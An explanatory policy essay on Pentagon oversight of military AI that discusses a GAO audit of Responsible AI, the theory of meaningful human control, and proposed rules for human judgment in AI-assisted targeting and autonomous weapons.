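The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees its AI in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. It concerns "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach began with ethical principles adopted in 2020. A May 2021 memo added six "tenets", and a 2022 plan divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks.

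For the audit, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to the summer of 2025.

| Finding | Out of ten |
|---|---|
| The office had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
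| The project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| The official didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously | 3 |
| The organization had set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| The organization had taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance | 7 |

The four projects in the second row are the most worrying, but accounts of them differ slightly. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes requirements that weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could mean that some contradicted the tenets. According to EconoTimes, the officials said no requirements matched the tenets, which may mean only that nobody had written the tenets into the specifications. The second reading seems likelier, since the officials were describing their own projects. They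 also weren't admitting to breaking a binding rule, because the tenets are in a memo and not a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR.

The groups that should help these projects are short of staff and have sometimes stopped meeting. The Pentagon authorized ten Responsible AI positions in its AI office in 2023, but only three were filled as of February 2026, and officials doubted they would fill the rest. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the council for coordinating the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished.

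Secrecy hampers the military's own staff as well as outsiders such as suppliers, who often can't see how the military uses their models. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment. The Air Force complained that it couldn't learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models.

The meaning of "responsible" has changed too. GAO notes that under the January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI is to use models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons could therefore count against its model under a program meant to make AI trustworthy. The department had also moved the AI office in August 2025, so that it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, instead of the deputy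 secretary. Michael negotiated with Anthropic over its restrictions.

GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council and deal with its shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both but hadn't done either by October 22, NPR reports. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither would show whether an officer's approval affects a strike.

The ten projects are also a small sample, and GAO warns against generalizing from them. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and its officials thought the true number was probably higher. The survey also examined each project separately, so an image matcher and a ranking program could both have passed without anyone asking whether one supplies data to the other.

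### Who could oversee the whole chain

| Overseer | What they can see | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | How the model fails in tests | Refuse to sell, or change the next model | They rarely learn about particular strikes, and the customer pays them |
| Military lawyers | The file on a strike, and weapons under review | Advise against a strike or a weapon | They may see only what the software put in the file |
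| Inspectors | Records from several offices and contractors | Investigate and recommend changes | They usually arrive after the strike |
| Congress | Whatever it can make the Pentagon disclose | Pass laws, issue subpoenas and withhold money | It is slow, and the Pentagon controls most of the information |

Suppliers understand the model better than the other overseers do, but they know the least about the strike. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* also warns that industry leaders are taking a larger part in testing and overseeing technologies they profit from. Suppliers may help most by telling the other overseers what to look for, such as a model's tendency to confuse similar trucks when the pictures come from different angles.

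Military lawyers are the only overseers in the table who regularly review a strike before it happens. A lawyer who asks for the original photographs could prevent the strike on the vehicle. But a lawyer with hundreds of files is as short of time as the commander, who can usually overrule the lawyer's advice.

Inspectors are in the best position to recognize a targeting process that someone has split into pieces, because they can obtain the translation from one office, the ranking from another and the approval log from a third. They can also check whether officials kept their promises. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) lists one recommendation as closed, meaning that inspectors had verified the correction, and another as agreed but unfinished. That evaluation covered how the AI office governs and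 buys AI, not strikes, but inspectors could follow up on missing approval logs in the same way.

Inspectors and lawyers depend on leaders who may not welcome their findings. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, and Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force a month later.

Congress's great advantage in overseeing the Pentagon is its independence. A single senator can only write letters, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Congress as a whole can make record-keeping a condition of funding. But Congress is too slow to supervise individual systems. GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, long enough for the Pentagon to replace a model many times at the pace the January memo requires.

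It would probably be most useful for Congress to require the records and for inspectors to read them. An inspector who picked 50 strikes at random each year could trace each one back to its original images and reports, no matter who supplied the software. The hypothetical strike couldn't be traced this way if the image matcher kept no copy of the two photographs.

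## Where a requirement of human judgment can hold

An inspector who traces a mistaken strike back to its photographs can find the comparison that went wrong. The inspector may also find that nobody involved understood how the software compared the pictures, or thought that checking them was their job. Under the theory that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), such a strike was not under meaningful human control, even if an officer approved it. Diplomats and campaigners had used the phrase for years without a detailed theory of its meaning, and the two philosophers proposed two conditions for such control.

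### What meaningful human control requires

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If a commander wants to spare children, a weapon tracks that reason only if it would hold fire when children were present and strike when they weren't. A single strike that happens to hit an empty truck is weak evidence of tracking, because tracking depends on what the system would have done if the facts had been different.

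Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work well, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that matches trucks could likewise get good results for a bad reason, for example by comparing the road surface.

The hypothetical strike fails this condition because there were two vehicles and everything went ahead as it would have with one. An army could test for this in an exercise by replacing one of the photographs with a picture of a school bus and seeing whether any person or program stops the strike.

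The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who helped to design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

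Tracing can fail even when nobody has bad intentions. The programmers may know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, as the condition requires. The reports about Minab describe a similar situation, in which some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence but Palantir didn't consider that its responsibility.

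Scholars disagree about whether a person must be involved at the moment of attack. Asaro and O'Connell think someone must always make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda thinks NATO's targeting procedures can provide enough control even if nobody takes part in the final stage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that following the procedures is enough. A commander would have to understand how accurate the weapon is, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with it and how well its operators were trained. The commander might not know all this, even with an official duty to know it.

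The theory is more useful for diagnosing failures than as a rule, because it doesn't settle how much responsiveness is enough or whose reasons count. Control is necessary for an acceptable strike but doesn't guarantee one, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control of that weapon. Diplomats also need more specific wording. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that policymakers need a careful taxonomy of the various ways people can control AI weapons before they can write workable rules.

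### Four criteria for a workable line

Three criteria for such a rule follow from the theory, and the fourth comes mostly from the conditions of war.

- **It doesn't depend on how tasks are divided.** The rule should give the same answer whether one program did all the work or seven did a part each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require control "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" separate a person from the result.
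- **Someone with authority can observe it.** They want the system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable. In practice, a commander, lawyer or inspector has to be able to see whether people followed the rule, and do something if they didn't.
- **A formal click can't satisfy it.** Being present isn't control if the person is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they take from earlier work by Horowitz and Scharre.
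- **Forces could accept it in war.** Crews will abandon a rule that gets them killed, and then it protects nobody.

### Rules about what people must do

The simplest requirement is that a person release each weapon, which is close to what Asaro and O'Connell want. Anthropic's proposal seems looser. *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes the company's safeguards as requiring a human to remain in the kill chain, which could mean at any point in it. A rule about release is easy to observe, and an army can't avoid it by splitting up the earlier work, but a person can satisfy it with just a click. *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes this objection to the company's position, which seems to treat the mere presence of a person who authorizes the strike as the central safeguard.

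A more demanding rule would require a person to originate each nomination or verify it independently. An analyst would either find the target through their own work or review the original material and reach a conclusion before seeing the software's. Representative Beyer's bill comes close to this rule by requiring a second source. The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari 2026) examines what that duty involves when a machine selects them.

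A verification requirement is the rule most likely to have saved the vehicle in the hypothetical strike, because an analyst would have had to open both photographs. It should also be acceptable for most planned strikes. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* maintains that analysts already verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision. If so, the rule would require little change from the US military, though the reports on Minab suggest that staff sometimes skip the checking. Logs would be only partial evidence that an analyst had really checked.

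A third rule would allow no automatic path from nomination to release. A person would have to transfer each target from the software that proposes it to the software that sends the weapon. Talbert's proposal to separate "find" from "engage" is similar, but it separates people rather than programs. According to the summary in SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, the analyst who finds a target shouldn't be the commander who authorizes the attack, and the irreversible parts of the kill chain should stay slow. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* also recommends that targeting doctrine codify the decision points for human intervention.

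An integration review could find such a path, so compliance with this rule is easier to check than an officer's reasoning, but the review has to cover the whole chain. Even then, someone can comply by copying coordinates from one screen to another without thinking.

The last rule of this kind sets a minimum amount of evidence and review time for each decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a "temporal minimum", which would make semi-autonomous operation the default and fully autonomous attacks a "mission-tailored exception". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other things, the speed and scale of military systems are "within the cognitive capacities of users" and life-and-death decisions aren't automated in practice. It doesn't suggest a specific number of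 minutes for review.

A minimum review time, such as ten minutes, is easy to log, but an officer can spend all of it looking at a tidy file that is wrong. Requiring certain evidence, such as two sources and a photograph less than a month old, is more promising. Dividing the work can defeat this requirement too, if two programs' reports on the same photograph look like two sources.

### Rules about the weapon

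The ICRC proposes two bans and a set of limits. One ban would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, which are those whose users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain how the weapons work and what they will do. Likely examples are some swarms and weapons that use machine learning, especially machine learning weapons that can change their behavior after activation.

Some military authors dislike opaque software for their own reasons. The Modern War Institute calls black-box systems a liability because commanders answer directly for the legality of a strike. It also rejected a simpler statistical method for analyzing targets because the method tended to treat speed, altitude and heading as unrelated. It will be hard to agree on how predictable a system must be. A broad reading of the ban could cover most drones that use machine learning to choose targets, and armies would resist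 that.

The other ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at that moment, and a profile based on shape or heat is a poor way to detect the change. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, also defended this ban on ethical grounds, as a way to safeguard humanity, so better sensors wouldn't remove the whole case for it. Lawyers would still have to settle awkward cases such as a drone that hunts motorcycles, which is formally aimed at objects but will mostly kill riders.

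For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants these limits:

- The weapon may attack only things that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars and warships. A bridge or a house becomes a military target only because of its use or intended use, which may change while the weapon is in the air.
- Users must limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- Civilians and civilian objects must not be present.
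- A person must, as far as feasible, be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon must destroy or disable itself.

These limits exist because the commander has to judge every possible strike before activating the weapon. That may be feasible for a half-hour search of 4 square kilometers. A six-hour search of 100 square kilometers is 300 times as large, measured as area multiplied by time, and a bus is far more likely to appear during it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest something similar for self-driving cars, which could have separate lanes to keep them away from cyclists they can't handle.

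Armies could probably accept most of these limits, since they already follow many of them. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles and radars, and use most of them only where there are no civilians. Mines are the exception, and also the ICRC's main precedent. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. In 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines, but mines designed for vehicles remained legal.

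The ICRC's proposals have the same gap as the UN draft when targeting is divided into steps. Its paper expressly excludes decision-support software, so Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, would fall outside both proposed bans and all the proposed limits.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to agreement on the rule that AI must not decide to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control of that decision. The United States had made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

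The broader version is better because a president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack. If software wrongly reported one, that report could largely determine the response, even though the president would formally make the decision. But the rule is unusually easy for militaries to accept, since such decisions are very rare and no government gains from a mistaken launch, and it offers little guidance for a war with a thousand strikes a day.

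### How the lines compare

| Line | Unaffected by dividing the work | Observable | A click isn't enough | Acceptable in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person releases each weapon | Yes | Yes | No | Not for missile defense |
| A person originates or verifies each nomination | Yes, if they use original material | Partly | Yes | For most planned strikes |
| No automatic path from nomination to release | Only if someone checks the whole chain | Yes | No | Not for missile defense |
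| Minimum evidence and review time | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Only when there is time |
| No unpredictable autonomous weapons | Yes, if testers try the parts together | Partly | Only while the weapon picks targets | Disputed |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Yes | Mostly | Only while the weapon picks targets | Disputed |
| Limits on target type, area and duration | Yes | Yes | Only while the weapon picks targets | Mostly, and often current practice |
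| No AI decision to use nuclear weapons | Partly | Only inside each government | Partly | Yes |

No line passes all four tests. Verification does best on the click, which defeats most of the others, but it is the slowest.

### The military case against strict lines

The most obvious objection to requiring human judgment is speed. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 kilometers away, the crew has about 67 seconds when the missile flies at 300 meters a second, and about 22 seconds at 900. If ten missiles arrive together and a person must release every shot, the crew could respond too slowly to save the ship.

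This is a good reason to make an exception, but not to give up the rule elsewhere. An incoming missile is military by nature, and a sailor can supervise the gun and stop it, so the ICRC's limits allow such defenses. The exception should cover missiles and other projectiles but not crewed aircraft, because an airliner can be mistaken for a military plane, as Iran Air Flight 655 was when a US warship shot it down in 1988.

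Time is also short in some attacks. A scenario in The Cove gives a commander ninety seconds to respond to a target recommendation that arrives at 2:47 a.m. from a model supplied by a partner country. Such a deadline can come from the enemy, as when a rocket launcher is about to drive away, or from staff working quickly through a list. A strike on a building can usually be delayed an hour, and the building in Minab had stood there for years. The ICRC says that choosing a weapon too fast for anyone to stop doesn't legally excuse an army from precautions it could have taken with a slower one.

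Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so a rule requiring a person to confirm the target just before impact would ground many of the drones in Ukraine. But commanders can apply other rules before launch. An analyst can verify the target while the link works, and the drone can be programmed with boundaries and an expiry time. If it loses the approved target, it can disable itself instead of looking for another. The drawback is that the army will lose some drones that might have found a real target. A 1907 treaty on sea mines set a precedent by requiring some mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

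Commanders also worry about enemies who accept no such limits. Schogol, a reporter for Task & Purpose, quotes the retired US lieutenant general Ross Coffman as saying that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. Coffman's example is a weapon that detects movement and automatically fires. Copying such a weapon seems unwise, because it would also fire at refugees, livestock and its own side's patrols. Fast defenses against it would be more useful, and the exception for incoming projectiles allows some of them.

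A more serious version of this worry is that an enemy who skips verification can attack more targets per day. A treaty could reduce that advantage if both sides kept to it. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 governments backed such a treaty midway through the November conference, but Løvold reports that the United States and Russia blocked it there. The complaint that adversaries have no limits would be more persuasive if the United States were trying to get them to accept limits.

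Still, a treaty might not work. The ICRC's history of earlier bans is more encouraging about weapons that no army had yet fielded, such as blinding lasers, than about mines, which some military powers won't give up before their rivals do. Autonomous weapons that attack radars and missiles are already in service, so banning them completely looks hopeless. Weapons that hunt people are much rarer, and a ban on them has a better chance now than it will after several armies depend on them.

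The objection from accuracy is the hardest to dismiss because it is based on protecting civilians, which is also what the rules are supposed to do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some people see AI as a way to minimize civilian casualties, while others argue that it can't replace professional judgment. If software distinguishes buses from military trucks better than analysts do, requiring analysts to choose the targets could kill more people.

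An army can require both an analyst and the software to approve each attack. If analysts alone would wrongly approve 50 of 1,000 civilian vehicles and the software alone would wrongly approve 20, together they would wrongly approve at most 20, and only about one if their errors are independent. So adding the analyst can't make the result for civilians worse than using the software alone, provided that the software still has to approve every target. But the army would miss more real targets. If the analyst and the software each wrongly reject 10% of them, together they reject up to 20%. A commander might reasonably find that unacceptable against a column of tanks in the desert but acceptable in a city.

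Autonomous weapons may also be less accurate in war than in tests. The ICRC points out that enemies hack and deceive them, which makes them less reliable than in peacetime. A second check that works differently from the first is more valuable when an enemy is trying to fool the first.

### Which lines work together

Several of these rules fail on their own because each leaves a gap that another closes. Suppose 100 targets are wrongly nominated, and the approver catches 20% of the mistakes they receive. If the only rule is that a person must release each weapon, 80 wrong strikes go ahead. Adding analysts who catch 60% of the mistakes by checking the original material reduces this to 32. But if an automatic path lets 30 of the nominations skip both checks, the total rises to about 52. Verification therefore needs the ban on automatic paths, though the ban achieves little by itself.

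Neither rule controls what happens after launch, when the drone may lose the verified truck and find another. Limits on target type, area and duration cover that period. They offer little protection against a mistake in the file, because a drone can stay within the permitted area and time and still hit the wrong vehicle.

The rules would have to vary with the target. For a building, an army could require full verification, recent evidence and a minimum review time. For a moving launcher, it could drop the minimum time but still have a second person look at the original images. For an incoming missile, it would have to rely on supervision and tight limits on the target type. Bans on unpredictable weapons and on autonomous attacks on people would apply throughout, since they remove the cases a commander is least able to judge in advance.

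The tracing condition also requires commanders to know how their software fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a standard document that lists known failure modes, representative training data and appropriate uses. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Craig Douglas Albert's proposal, as summarized by SoftwareSeni, would give such rules some force by defining meaningful human control in statute and making funding for military AI depend on the Pentagon showing that it complies.

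Even the full set of rules wouldn't prevent every mistake. If the two vehicles in the hypothetical strike looked identical in both photographs, a careful analyst would probably accept the match too. Only different evidence, such as continuous drone footage of one of them, would show that there were two.

Verification would also limit the scale of a war. An army whose analysts can properly check 300 nominations a day could make at most 300 such strikes a day, even if its software found 5,000 targets. Human Rights Watch's demand that scale stay within users' cognitive capacities is a limit of this kind. Commanders would probably resist this limit more than any other rule here, because armies bought the software largely to get past it.
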